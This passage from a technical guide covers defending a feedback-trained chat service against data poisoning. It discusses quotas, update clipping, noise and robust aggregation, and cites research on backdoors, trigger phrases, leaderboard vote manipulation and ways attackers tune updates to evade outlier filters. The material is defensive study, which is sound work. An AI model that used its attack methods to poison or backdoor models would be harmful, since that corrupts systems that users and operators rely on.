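The formula's accuracy depends on the estimate of m. At a quota of five items per account, it would take 40 accounts to supply the 200 items behind the insecure code, and 1,000 accounts to supply the 5,000 that got false claims into some open-ended answers. An operator should use the lowest plausible estimate of m for the most harmful behaviour.

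The formula also counts only items that are in the training data at the same time. An online learner starts each round from the previous day's model, so deleted feedback may still have some effect. Limiting the build-up of these effects requires a budget over time as well as a quota.

### Why rare subjects need their own limit

A quota on each account's total feedback does not limit how much of that feedback can target one subject. Suppose the example service accepts about 23,000 items a day, of which 15 concern a small company. An attacker with 20 accounts adds 100 items about that company. These make up less than half a percent of the day's feedback but 87% of the feedback on the company. On a day when no honest user mentions the company, all the feedback on it comes from the attacker.

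Hillel and colleagues suspect that feedback on other subjects does little to counteract an attack on one subject. If they are right, the attacker's share of the feedback on that subject matters more than their share of all feedback.

An item that few people have rated is easier to manipulate. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, raising a model with 2,443 votes by four places took 381 hostile votes, while the same rise took 3,127 for a model with 47,703 votes.

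Concentrated feedback can distort a result even when every vote is sincere. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) used a public set of more than 100,000 votes from the site behind Chatbot Arena. For each model, the researchers found the language in which it ranked highest and added as many as 10,000 copies of real votes in that language. They report that each type of attack they tested, including this one, could lift a model by up to 15 to 20 places. Checking votes for honesty would not stop this attack, because the attacker only chooses the language of the questions and votes for the better answer.

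The operator can start by limiting how many items each account contributes on one subject. With a limit of one, the attacker's 20 accounts still supply 57% of the items about the company (20, against 15 honest ones), so the operator also needs to cap each source's share of the training weight on a subject.

If the cap is 1%, at least 100 sources are needed to make up the full weight, but only 35 have given feedback about the company. The operator can wait to use the feedback until more people have contributed, or fill the remaining 65% with trusted examples about the company, such as answers that staff have checked. The attacker's share then falls to 20%. Unlike feedback on other subjects, the trusted examples directly counter the false claim.

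The cap also slows honest corrections. If the model is wrong about the company, the 15 people who point this out have only 15% of the weight, and the trusted examples may repeat the mistake. The cap would also slow corrections about small languages and rare diseases. When a few sources supply most of the feedback on a subject, a sensible response is to have a person check the claim before the model learns from it.

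A subject is hard to define. If the category is as broad as "business", feedback about one company gets lost among feedback about others. If it is too narrow, an attacker can spread one false claim over many categories and use a fresh allowance in each. A second limit, on the number of subjects per account, helps prevent this. *Plume* (2022) describes a Google system for private data analysis that includes such a limit, and notes that some people, such as an avid cook, may honestly contribute to many categories. An operator could limit each account by language, by broad topic and by named person or company at the same time.

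### Choosing the quota from honest use

A quota should leave most honest users unaffected while making an attack expensive. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* suggests setting the limit at a chosen point in the distribution of honest use, such as the median. A few extremely active accounts can raise the average a lot but barely move the median.

Suppose that on a typical day at the example service, 6,000 sources give one item each, 3,000 give four, 900 give ten and 100 give 200. That makes 47,000 items, and the most active 1% of sources supply 43% of them. The table compares three quotas. The last column assumes that an attack needs 100 items and that each day's data is used only once.

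| Daily quota | Sources affected | Items kept | Accounts an attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 47,000 | 1 |
| 10 | 100 | 28,000 | 10 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 23,000 | 20 |
| 1 (the median) | 4,000 | 10,000 | 100 |

A quota of ten affects only 1% of sources, but it still lets the attacker with ten accounts submit the estimated 100 items the attack needs. Lowering the quota to five discards another 5,000 items and limits this attacker to half of what the attack needs. Setting it at the median gives the best protection but discards almost four fifths of the feedback. For this service, five looks like a reasonable choice, provided the estimate of 100 items is roughly right.

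The operator can also set the quota from the number of accounts an attacker can afford. If that number is k, the quota must be below m/(kW). With m = 100, k = 10 and W = 10 days of data in use, the quota must be below one item a day, which is too low to be useful. The operator would then have to keep less data, apply the quota to the whole training set instead of to each day, or switch to a unit that is harder to acquire in bulk.

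Counting discarded items can understate the loss. The 100 heaviest users in the example lose 95% of their feedback at a quota of ten. Some of them may be bots, but others may be translators, programmers or doctors who use the service all day and notice mistakes that most people miss. On a specialised subject, they may be the only people giving useful feedback. To measure the loss, the operator can train one model with the quota and one without it, then compare them on questions written by specialists. The difference probably wouldn't show up in an overall satisfaction score.

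The algorithm in *Scalable contribution bounding to achieve privacy* allows a separate limit for each user, so an operator could give a larger quota to people whose past corrections proved right. But a patient attacker could earn the larger quota with months of good feedback, or buy an account that already has it. It is safer to verify expertise outside the product, for example by hiring specialists under contract. The operator can also send feedback above the quota to human reviewers, who can act on a good correction without giving its author more weight in training.

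## Clipping each source's update

A quota limits how many items a source can supply, but a single item can still change the model a lot if it differs sharply from what the model predicts. A device that computes its own update can also ignore its data and send any vector. Clipping addresses both problems by limiting the length of each source's update.

### The algorithm

In each round, the operator's software takes four steps:

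1. It groups the round's records by source.
2. It computes one update per source, usually by averaging the updates that the source's records call for.
3. It measures the update's length and multiplies the update by min(1, C/length), where C is the clipping threshold.
4. It averages the results over all sources, multiplies the average by the server step and adds it to the model's parameters.

If an update is no longer than C, the multiplier is 1 and the update stays the same. A longer update shrinks to length C but keeps its direction. With C = 1, Ana's update (length 1) and Ben's (about 0.82) stay the same, while Cleo's hostile update shrinks to about (−0.01, 1). The average of the three is then about (0.13, 0.33) instead of the (0, 10) Cleo wanted.

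The average has to give every source the same weight. Some federated systems give more weight to devices that report more examples, and Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) point out in *BackFed* that hostile devices can exaggerate that number. The software should also reject any update that contains an invalid number, because the number stays invalid when it is scaled down and then corrupts the average.

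Training software that supports clipping often clips each example separately, because many privacy methods require it. A source with 500 examples then contributes 500 vectors, each of length up to C. If they all point the same way, the source can have 500 times the influence of a source with one example.

Real data can be even more lopsided. Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, used emails from the energy company Enron, where the median sender had 2 records and the most prolific had 5,049. Clipping per example would let the most prolific sender have about 2,500 times the median sender's influence. The researchers tested two remedies while fine-tuning small language models. One averages each user's gradients before clipping, as in the steps above. The other keeps per-example clipping but accepts at most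 k records per user, so nobody has more than k times the influence of a user with one record.

### How far an attacker can move the model in one round

Suppose an attacker controls k of the n sources in a round. After clipping, each hostile update has a length of at most C. Vectors add up to the greatest length when they all point the same way, so the hostile updates sum to a length of at most kC. The server divides by n and multiplies by the server step:

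largest push = server step × kC/n.

For the example service, this is 1 × (10 × 1)/10,000 = 0.001. The attacker can achieve it by sending ten identical updates of length 1.

An attacker who takes over sources that would otherwise have been honest can change the round's result by twice as much, because ten hostile updates replace ten honest ones. In the worst case, the honest updates would have pointed in exactly the opposite direction, so the result changes by 2kC/n, or 0.002.

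The effect of a 0.001 push depends on what everyone else sends. If 10,000 updates of length 1 pointed in unrelated directions, they would mostly cancel out, and their average would have a length of about 1/√10,000 = 0.01. An attacker with 0.1% of the sources could then push a tenth as hard as all the honest users combined. The attacker's push might be the only one on a subject that no one else rates.

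The n in the formula is the number of sources in the round, which can be much smaller than the number of users. With a threshold of 3, one attacker among 30 sources can push the model by 0.1, a hundred times as far as the attacker at the example service. The push also depends on the server step. If an operator halves C and then doubles the server step because the model learns too slowly, the attacker can push the model as far as before. The formula covers only one round, and small pushes can add up over many rounds.

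### Choosing the threshold

A threshold far above the usual length of honest updates lets attackers send longer updates than anyone else, while one far below it shortens almost every update and slows learning. *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) tested several thresholds on two image models. For a model that reads handwritten digits, a threshold of 10 didn't stop an attack, 0.1 slowed learning, and 1 stopped the attack with hardly any loss of accuracy. For a model that recognises objects, the corresponding thresholds were 30, 1 and 5, so an operator can't copy a threshold from another system.

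The simplest approach is to run some rounds with trusted data, measure the update lengths and fix C slightly above most of them. But Lycklama and colleagues note that honest updates usually shrink as a model converges, so a fixed threshold later lets attackers send updates that are larger relative to honest ones. The pattern also differs between tasks. *On the Convergence of DP-SGD with Adaptive Clipping* (2024) illustrates this with six federated learning problems in which the lengths rose and fell in different ways.

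The operator can instead set C at a quantile, the length that a chosen share of updates do not exceed. The median is the 50% quantile. Andrew, Thakkar and colleagues (2019), in *Differentially Private Learning with Adaptive Clipping*, give a rule for tracking a quantile from round to round:

new C = old C × e^(−0.2 × (b − γ)),

where γ is the target share and b is the share of updates that were within the old C. If the target is 50% and 70% of updates were within the threshold, C falls by about 4%. If none were, C rises by about 10.5%, and at that rate it grows tenfold in fewer than 25 rounds. That is quick for a system that runs many rounds a day, but the example service would need more than three weeks, so it should start from a sensible estimate.

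Under this rule, each device only has to report whether its update was within the threshold, which also limits the damage from false reports. Ten lying sources out of 10,000 can change b by at most 0.001. If the operator used the average length instead, one source could claim a length of a million and raise the average by 100. A target quantile above 99.9% is also risky, because the attacker's ten sources could report every round that their updates were too long, and C would grow without limit. A fixed ceiling on C would prevent this.

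Researchers disagree about how low the quantile can go. Andrew and colleagues found that clipping at the median did as well as the best fixed threshold on five of six tasks. Lycklama and colleagues expected the median to slow learning too much, so they used 1.5 times the median. This stopped the attacks on common inputs without slowing training. The right choice probably depends on the task and the server step, so an operator should compare several values on honest data.

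A low threshold mainly affects people the model serves badly, because their feedback calls for the largest changes. Suppose feedback from each of 90 people would raise a parameter by 1, while feedback from each of ten others, who write in an unusual dialect, would lower it by 9. The plain average is zero. With C = 1, each of the ten updates is clipped to −1, so the average becomes (90 − 10)/100 = 0.8 and the parameter moves in the majority's direction.

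More training may not correct this. *Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning* (2026) gives an example where clipping at a fixed quantile leaves a lasting bias, and proves that varying the quantile over time can control it. As a first check, an operator can record how often the software clips updates from each language or region. If it clips one group's updates far more often than others', C may be suppressing legitimate corrections.

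### What happened when researchers attacked clipped models

Clipping works well against attackers who only want to make a model less accurate. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that a simple limit on the length of each update protected models about as well as much more complicated aggregation rules. When there was no attack, the model reached 86.6% accuracy on an image task with or without the limit. The evidence is more mixed for backdoors and other narrow attacks.

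*Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) reported encouraging early results for clipping. The researchers trained a model on digits handwritten by 3,383 people, with 30 of them in each round. One of the 30 was always an attacker trying to make the model read certain writers' 7s as 1s. The attacker knew the threshold and sent updates that stayed within it. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates were shorter than 2. A threshold of 3 stopped the attack with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy. A threshold of 5 stopped it only when the researchers also added a little random noise to every parameter.

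Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, had reached a less favourable conclusion with a model that predicts the next word in Reddit posts. The attacker wanted it to complete certain phrases with chosen words, such as "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". When the attacker controlled 50 of a round's 1,000 participants, some of the backdoors worked after a single round despite clipping and noise. Settings strict enough to stop them made the model much worse at its ordinary task.

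Clipping still had some effect in that experiment. A threshold of 15 eliminated five of the ten phrases from one test because they needed longer updates. Phrases with rare words were easier to attack. Replacing "is" with the rarer "tastes" in the pasta example halved the length of the update the attacker needed, from 53.3 to 26.7.

Later experiments help explain the different results. In *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020), Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro repeated the digit experiment with a different backdoor, in which one white pixel made the model read any digit as 0. They also attacked a word-prediction model with sentences such as "people in London are aggressive". Dao and colleagues compared a 300-round attack with a single-round attack that used greatly enlarged updates. The attacker controlled 10% of all devices in both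 cases.

| Experiment | Attack success without clipping | Attack success with clipping |
|---|---|---|
| Naseri and colleagues: digits, threshold 3 | 88% | 7% |
| Same attack, threshold 5 | 88% | 37% |
| Same authors: three sentences about London | 78–83% | 60–70% |
| Dao and colleagues: object images, one round | 99.4% | 0% |
| Same authors: object images, 300 rounds | 58.2% | 48.9% |

Clipping therefore works very well against a sudden takeover by a few enormous updates, but much less well against an attacker who repeatedly sends updates of ordinary length. The results for the London sentences may be worse than they would be in a large service, because the attacker was one of only about ten participants in each round.

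How well clipping works also depends on which inputs the attacker targets. Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, planted backdoors using inputs that honest participants almost never have, such as photographs of Southwest Airlines planes labelled as trucks. These backdoors got past clipping even when the attacker took part in only one round in ten. In some tests, the attacker succeeded just by training on the mislabelled pictures, without altering the resulting update. The attack was weaker when honest participants had some of the same pictures with correct labels.

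Lycklama and colleagues compared attacks on common and rare inputs, with one attacker among the 30 or 40 participants in every round. With a threshold of 1.5 times the median, the attack on common inputs never succeeded more than 10% of the time. The attack on rare inputs reached 50% success after 75 rounds for the digit model and 500 rounds for the object model. They argue that an attacker would struggle to take part so often in a large federated system, where the server picks a few devices at random. The example service doesn't have that protection because it uses every source every day, but its attacker holds a much smaller share of each round, so an attack would probably take longer.

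Attackers can also design a trigger to suit the model. *DOPA* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a single hostile device using such a trigger succeeded 70–100% of the time in most tests against 12 defences. Poisoning may not account for all of that success, since a carefully designed pattern can fool even an unpoisoned model, which no limit on training can prevent. Dao and colleagues saw one kind of trigger work up to 60% of the time before the attacker had sent any poisoned updates.

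### Adding noise

Noise is a useful supplement to clipping because a backdoor may depend on small, precise changes to the parameters, which random changes can disrupt. After averaging the clipped updates, the software draws a random number for each parameter from a bell curve centred on zero and adds it to the average. When Naseri and colleagues did this in the digit experiment with a threshold of 5, the attack's success rate fell from 37% to 16% with little effect on ordinary accuracy.

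It helped less with the sentences about London, where attacks still succeeded 55–60% of the time. The model's accuracy at predicting words fell from 20% to 17%, a sizeable loss for a keyboard. Noise can also harm some users more than others. Wang and colleagues found that it reduced accuracy more on correctly labelled pictures of Southwest planes than on ordinary pictures of planes. The noise in these tests was also too small to give a meaningful formal guarantee of privacy.

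An operator can start with a small amount of noise, measure accuracy on both common and rare subjects, and increase the noise until the loss of accuracy becomes unacceptable. If the largest acceptable amount doesn't stop a simulated attack, the operator needs another defence.

### Why a small push can still have a large effect

The one-round bound assumes that the server multiplies the average update by a fixed step size and adds the result to the parameters. Many systems first pass the average through an optimiser, which sets how far each parameter moves. Adam, a widely used one, divides a running average of each parameter's gradient by a measure of that gradient's recent size. If a parameter keeps receiving the same tiny gradient, Adam divides that gradient by roughly its own size, so the parameter moves by a full step.

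Suppose the attacker at the example service spreads the permitted push of 0.001 evenly over 100 parameters that no honest update touches. Each parameter receives 0.0001, since √(100 × 0.0001²) = 0.001. If Adam's step size is 0.01, each parameter eventually moves by about 0.01 per round. The total change per round then has length √(100 × 0.01²) = 0.1, which is 100 times the bound.

Honest updates change most parameters in most models, so the effect would usually be smaller. But in the word-prediction model that Bagdasaryan and colleagues attacked, 94% of the parameters represented individual words, and each participant changed only the ones for words in their own data, so the parameters for a rare word may receive almost no honest updates.

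The operator can avoid this problem by using a plain average on the server. Devices can still train with Adam, as long as the software clips their final updates. If the server must use Adam, the operator can increase the small constant that Adam adds to the divisor, so that tiny gradients stay small. Noise may have a similar effect. Andrew and colleagues found that optimisers like Adam worked less well with noise, perhaps because it inflated their measure of recent gradient size.

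Clipping limits how far users can move the reward model's parameters, but even a small change to the reward model can have a larger effect on the chat model, often called the policy, that the operator then trains to earn high scores. For example, when the operator generates four answers and trains the policy on the one with the highest score, a tiny change can decide which of two answers with nearly equal scores the policy learns from.

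The effect is easier to calculate for reinforcement learning with the usual penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the original model. If an answer's score rises by d and the other scores stay the same, the best policy under those scores multiplies the odds of that answer by e^(d/β). With β = 0.05, a rise of 0.1 multiplies the odds by about 7.4, so an answer the model used to give 5% of the time would appear 28% of the time.

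The limit on the reward model doesn't determine how much the policy will change, so the operator has to test the policy itself. Real training often stops well short of the best policy, and the reward model that Sanderson and colleagues poisoned barely affected the chat model.

Even without Adam or a reward model, a small change in parameters can cause a large change in behaviour. If a model gives two words almost equal probability and always picks the likelier one, a very small push can switch its choice. Wang and colleagues proved a more general result for a simple type of neural network. Suppose that changing certain inputs by a distance of at most ε is enough to fool the model. Under certain conditions, there is then a backdoor for those inputs that requires changing one layer's parameters by no more than

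ε × √m / ρ,

where m is the number of inputs the attacker targets and ρ measures how distinctly the layer represents different inputs. If small changes to the input can fool the model, and ρ is not too small, the backdoor is close to the current parameters. The theorem does not show that an attacker with limited updates can find it. But an operator can't conclude that a model is safe merely because each attacker can move it only 0.001 a day.

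### The cost of computing separate updates

Training software normally computes a single gradient for a whole batch of examples, which is fast but mixes the sources together. Clipping requires measuring the length of each source's update before combining the updates. *Privacy Enhanced PEFT* (2026) notes that storing separate gradients takes memory proportional to the number of examples times the number of parameters. For a model with 8 billion parameters, one gradient takes 16 gigabytes at two bytes per number. Storing one for each of the example service's 10,000 sources would take 160 terabytes.

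The software can save memory by processing one source at a time. It computes the source's update, clips it, adds it to a running total and deletes it. Memory then has to hold only two vectors the size of an update, but training loses much of the speed gained by processing many examples together. The operator can also shrink each update by training only a small set of added parameters, a method called LoRA, which Chua and colleagues used. With 20 million trainable parameters, an update takes about 40 megabytes.

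Another method, called ghost clipping, calculates the lengths without storing the gradients. For one input to a simple layer, the gradient's length equals the length of the input multiplied by the length of the error signal that training sends back to the layer. The input and error signal are both much smaller than the full gradient. The software uses them to calculate the length of each example's gradient, then runs the backward calculation again with each example scaled down as needed. *Is Weight Tying Still Beneficial for Decoder-Only LLMs in Private Settings* (2026) traces this idea from simple layers to large language models, and calls separate gradients the main bottleneck.

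Long texts make the calculation use more computing resources, because the software has to account for every pair of words or word fragments. *Efficient DP-SGD for LLMs with Randomized Clipping* (Ullah, Aketi and Gupta, 2026) reduces this burden by estimating the updates' lengths from random samples. In tests on a billion-parameter language model, this worked as well as the exact method and used much less memory. The operator should allow for some error, because an update will end up slightly longer than C if the software underestimates its length.

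These shortcuts usually measure the update from each example, but the operator needs to limit the update from each source. An easy solution is to average the lengths of the updates from a source's examples and use the average in place of the length of the source's combined update. The combined update is never longer than this average, so the limit still holds. However, the software will clip some sources more than necessary, especially people whose examples push the model in different directions.

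### When the server cannot see individual updates

Some federated systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals the sum of the updates to the server but hides each one. The devices add random numbers to their updates, and these numbers cancel out in the sum. In the three-person example, the second parameter's updates are 0.8 from Ana, −0.8 from Ben and 30 from Cleo. Ana might add 17, Ben might subtract 5 and Cleo might subtract 12. The server receives 17.8, −5.8 and 18, which add up to the correct total of 30 but don't reveal that almost all of it came from Cleo.

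Secure aggregation hides each device's update from the server. This protects people's privacy, since an update can reveal a lot about the data behind it, but it also prevents the server from clipping individual updates. The devices can clip their own updates, though an attacker who controls a device can skip that step. Bagdasaryan and colleagues add that the server can't trace a suspicious change to the device that sent it.

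Lycklama and colleagues designed a system in which each device sends a cryptographic proof that its hidden update is within the limit. The server can check the proof without learning anything else about the update, and it discards any update whose proof fails. The server also has to check that the random numbers from all the devices add up to the expected total. Otherwise, an attacker could send a short update but add a large number that doesn't cancel out. Lycklama and colleagues report that the system can handle models as large as those used in real federated services, which are far smaller than today's large chat models.

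Google's newer design for Gboard avoids these proofs by computing the updates on protected servers, where phone owners can't interfere with the clipping. Clipping is easier for a chat service that already stores its users' feedback, because its own software computes every update and can clip each one before adding it to the total.

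## Combining updates so that a minority cannot drag the result

Clipping limits the size of a malicious update, but the update still counts in the average. Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that a minority of arbitrary updates can move only a limited distance. Researchers have proposed dozens of these rules, mostly for federated learning. They work well when honest users send broadly similar updates, but when honest users differ, the rules tend to discard updates from unusual users along with those from attackers.

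### The main rules, tried on eleven numbers

Suppose eleven sources each propose a change to one parameter. Nine are honest and send 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1 and 1.2. Two are hostile and send −10. The average is −1.0, so the two hostile sources have reversed the direction of the change. Clipping at 1.5 turns each −10 into −1.5 and raises the average to about 0.55, which is in the right direction but only about half the honest sources' average of 1.0.

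The median is the middle value after sorting, which is 1.0 here. It would still be 1.0 if the hostile sources sent minus ten million. In a model with many parameters, the coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of each parameter separately, so the result can be a combination that nobody sent. The coordinate-wise median of Ana, Ben and Cleo's updates is (−0.2, 0.8), where the first number comes from Ben and the second from Ana.

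The trimmed mean sorts the values, removes the b smallest and the b largest, and averages the rest:

trimmed mean = (x₍b+1₎ + … + x₍n−b₎) / (n − 2b),

where x₍1₎ is the smallest of the n values and x₍n₎ the largest. With b = 2, the result is about 0.96. It falls slightly short of 1.0 because trimming also removes two honest values, 1.1 and 1.2, from the top.

The geometric median treats each update as a whole vector. It is the point v with the smallest total distance to all the updates:

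geometric median = the v that minimises ‖v − x₁‖ + … + ‖v − xₙ‖.

Each source pulls v towards its own update with the same force, however far away that update is, so an attacker gains little by sending an extreme update. For a single parameter, the geometric median is the ordinary median. For several parameters there is no simple formula, so the software approximates it through repeated passes over the updates.

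Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed in 2017, picks the one update that has the closest neighbours. The operator first decides how many hostile sources, f, the rule should withstand. Each update's score is then the sum of its squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours:

score(i) = Σ ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖², over the n − f − 2 updates xⱼ nearest to xᵢ.

Krum returns the update with the lowest score. With f = 2, each source's score is based on its seven nearest neighbours. A source that sent 1.0 scores 0.08 and one that sent −10 scores about 717, so Krum returns 1.0. Multi-Krum averages the m updates with the lowest scores. With m = 9, these are the nine honest values, and their average is also 1.0.

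FLTrust compares updates with a trusted reference instead of with one another. The operator computes a reference update g₀ from a small set of checked examples. Each source's weight is the cosine of the angle between its update and g₀, or zero if the cosine is negative. The software then rescales every update to the length of g₀ and takes the weighted average:

result = Σ wᵢ × (‖g₀‖ / ‖xᵢ‖) × xᵢ / Σ wᵢ, with wᵢ = max(0, cosine of the angle between xᵢ and g₀).

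If the reference is 1, the hostile updates point the opposite way and get no weight, so the result is 1.0.

*SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a survey and benchmark of attacks and defences, lists how many hostile sources each rule tolerates in theory and how the computation it needs grows. In the table, n is the number of sources, f the number of hostile ones and d the number of parameters.

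| Rule | Result for the eleven values | Hostile sources it tolerates | Computing cost grows with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | 1.0 | Fewer than half | n × d |
| Trimmed mean | 0.96 | Fewer than half, and at most b | n log n × d |
| Geometric median | 1.0 | Fewer than half | n × d for each pass |
| Krum | 1.0 | 2f + 2 < n | n² × d |
| Multi-Krum | 1.0 | 2f + 2 < n | n² × d |
| FLTrust | 1.0 | No fixed share, if the trusted examples are sound | n × d |

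With 10,000 sources, Krum has to compare about 50 million pairs of updates. Storage may be a bigger problem, because a median needs all 10,000 values of a parameter at once, while clipping can handle one update at a time. With 20 million trainable parameters at two bytes each, the example service would have to store 400 gigabytes of updates every day or compute them repeatedly. Secure aggregation rules out all six methods in their ordinary form.

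At the example service, the median also adds less protection than it does in the example with eleven numbers. Ten hostile sources among 10,000 can shift the middle of the list by about five places. If the honest values of each parameter follow a bell curve, that moves the median by about 0.00125 of their standard deviation. Clipping limits every update to length 1, so the shift over all parameters has a length of at most about 0.00125. With a clipped average, the same attacker can push the model by 0.001. The median is clearly better only when honest updates lie close together compared with the clipping threshold, as the nine honest values do in the eleven-number example.

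### When the outliers are honest

Now suppose that the two sources sending −10 are honest people who write in a minority dialect, which the model handles badly. The average of all eleven honest sources is −1.0, but the median is still 1.0 and the trimmed mean still 0.96, so both methods move the model in the direction that makes it worse for the dialect speakers. With clipping, their feedback at least cuts the change by nearly half. With the median, the parameter would still rise even if they made up five of the eleven sources.

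FLTrust makes the outcome depend on who wrote the trusted examples. If none of those examples are in the dialect, its speakers may get no weight even if they outnumber everyone else. In the three-person example, if the reference were (1, 0), which rewards detail, Ben's honest update of (−0.2, −0.8) would point slightly away from it, so he would get zero weight, just like Cleo.

No rule can avoid this conflict completely. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, measure a rule by its robustness coefficient:

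κ = the largest possible value of (squared distance from the result to the honest average) / (variance of the honest updates).

They prove that κ is at least f/(n − 2f) for every rule. To see why, suppose 90 sources send 0 and ten send 1, and the operator knows only that ten of the 100 may be hostile. If the ten that sent 1 are the attackers, the right answer is 0. If they are honest and the attackers are among the 90, the right answer is the honest average, 10/90, or about 0.11. The server receives the same numbers in both cases, so a rule that returns 0 to protect completely against ten attackers must also ignore ten honest people whose values differ from the rest.

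Attackers can use outlier removal to exclude an honest minority. In an example that Bareilles and colleagues construct, ten honest sources send −1, 80 honest sources send 0, and ten attackers send 0.99. Multi-Krum keeps the 90 updates with the lowest scores, which drops the honest minority because the attackers are slightly closer to the majority. The result is about 0.11, whereas the honest average is about −0.11. The attackers need to know roughly where the minority stands, but they could learn that by using the product in the same dialect.

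Bareilles and colleagues also give the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust, nine years after its invention. For 100 sources, ten of them attackers, their formulas put κ between 0.5 and 2.6 for Multi-Krum and between 1.2 and 6.6 for Krum. No rule can achieve a κ below 0.125. Because the two ranges overlap, the theory doesn't show which rule is better in the worst case, although Multi-Krum usually does better in experiments.

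Feedback about rare subjects can be lost in a similar way. In a word-prediction model like the one Bagdasaryan and colleagues attacked, the median change to a word's parameters is zero if fewer than half the sources use the word. This blocks any attack on the word, but also prevents the model from learning what the word means from anyone's feedback. At the example service, the 15 people who correct a claim about a small company could lose their influence in the same way, wherever the correction depends on parameters that other feedback doesn't change.

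*ProDiGy* (2025) explains that differences between honest participants make hostile updates increasingly hard to tell from honest ones. *LEAN* (2026), a method for fine-tuning models on devices with very different data, avoids this problem by assuming that every participant is honest.

One remedy is to average small groups of sources before applying a robust rule. *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (2025) describes a version called bucketing, which forms the groups at random. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 honest sources speak the dialect and send −10, while the rest send 1. The average is −0.1 and the median is 1. If the software shuffles the sources into 1,000 groups of ten, a typical group contains one dialect speaker and has an average of −0.1. The median of the group averages is also −0.1, so the dialect speakers influence the result again. Ten attackers can spoil at most ten of the 1,000 groups,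 which isn't enough to move this median.

Bucketing works here because the honest minority is 100 times as large as the attacking one. It can't help an honest minority as small as the attacker's group. It also fails when attackers are common, because one hostile source can spoil a whole bucket. In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, which had far more attackers than the example service, bucketing combined with Krum had the lowest average accuracy of all the defences under attacks on updates.

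Another approach gives people partly separate models. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning* (Toso, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) gives each participant a personal final layer and applies robust aggregation only to the shared layers. Honest people can then disagree about the right output without pulling the shared parameters in different directions. A chat service could similarly train a small set of parameters for each language or region, but it would need enough honest feedback from every group.

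### The dispute over whether large services need these rules

Shejwalkar and colleagues doubt that a large service needs more than a limit on update length. They estimate that attackers could realistically control up to 0.1% of devices if they only fabricate data, and up to 0.01% if they manipulate updates. To manipulate updates, an attacker would have to buy phones at about $25 each or infect other people's, and also break into the software and keep up with every change to the app. Even when attackers controlled 1% of devices, the attacks usually lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, whether the server used clipping, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean.

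The researchers also tested how much fabricated data each hostile device needed. On two of their three datasets, attacks did negligible damage to a plain average when no more than 1% of devices were hostile, even if each hostile device used 1,000 times as many examples as an honest one. They assume that real devices could process at most 100 times the usual amount in a round. Capping the size of each source's dataset therefore stops most attacks of this kind, even when updates are combined with a plain average.

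Some robust rules reduce accuracy more than the attacks do. On an image task with 1,000 participants and no attackers, Krum cut accuracy from 86.6% to 46.9%, while Multi-Krum reached 86.2%. Krum trains on one participant's update in each round and discards the rest, which greatly reduces accuracy when participants have different data.

One result in the same experiments favours the more complex rules. When 0.1% of devices attacked for 5,000 rounds, clipping lost up to five percentage points of accuracy, while Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean lost none. This difference may matter more for an online learner that runs for years than for a model that trains for a few weeks.

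The main objection to Shejwalkar and colleagues is that they left out backdoors and assumed the operator had already dealt with fake participants. A chat account usually costs less than a phone. An attacker who opened 1,000 accounts at the example service would control about 9% of its sources, far above the share their experiments treat as realistic.

Backdoors are harder to stop than attacks on accuracy. *Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that attackers can evade every outlier rule. A rule easily catches updates far from the honest average, but it has to accept updates close to that average or the model would learn nothing. An attacker can therefore adjust an update's distance from the average until it just passes. In a system with 20 participants, the researchers used this method to break all 13 defences they attacked, with at most four hostile participants and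 sometimes only one.

The researchers then combined outlier removal with a short period of extra training on clean data equal to 1–4% of the full training set. The extra training removes weak backdoors, and outlier removal forces attackers to keep their backdoors weak. The three best combinations withstood every attack tested.

These attackers controlled one participant in 20, or 5%, which is 50 times the attacker's share at the example service. They also saw every honest update before sending their own, so the experiments don't show that ten accounts among 10,000 could do the same. The remedy is still useful for a chat service, because its staff can check a few thousand clean examples more easily than they can identify the hostile accounts. The clean examples need to cover minority dialects and subjects too, or the extra training may erase what users taught the model about them.

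A broader benchmark by Zhang and colleagues tests 17 defences against 15 attacks on two image tasks, both when users' data is similar and when it differs. The table shows its averages for CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of objects, alongside the results Shejwalkar and colleagues obtained on the same pictures without an attack. The two set-ups differ, so the numbers are comparable only within a column.

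| Rule | Accuracy with no attack (Shejwalkar and colleagues) | Accuracy under attacks on updates (Zhang and colleagues) | Success of attacks through data, mostly backdoors (Zhang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 86.6% | 57.2% | 57.9% |
| Clipping | 86.6% | 65.4% | 54.5% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 84.2% | 68.8% | 54.5% |
| Trimmed mean | 86.6% | 61.8% | 62.2% |
| Geometric median | 84.6% | 66.8% | 51.7% |
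| Krum | 46.9% | 60.2% | 9.0% |
| Multi-Krum | 86.2% | 64.6% | 8.6% |
| FLTrust | Not tested | 72.0% | 46.3% |

No rule does well on everything. The median and FLTrust protect accuracy but stop few backdoors on these pictures, while Multi-Krum stops most of them. Which rule works best also depends on the task. On handwritten digits, FLTrust was the best of the defences against both kinds of attack, and Multi-Krum was less accurate than a plain average under attacks on updates.

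FLTrust also performed best with large numbers of attackers. When Zhang and colleagues raised the share of hostile participants from 10% to 48%, FLTrust's accuracy fell by about 1%, compared with about 35% for Krum. But the trusted examples in the benchmark came from the same mix of data as the participants' own. If an operator's trusted examples leave out some users, the results will probably be worse, at least for those users.

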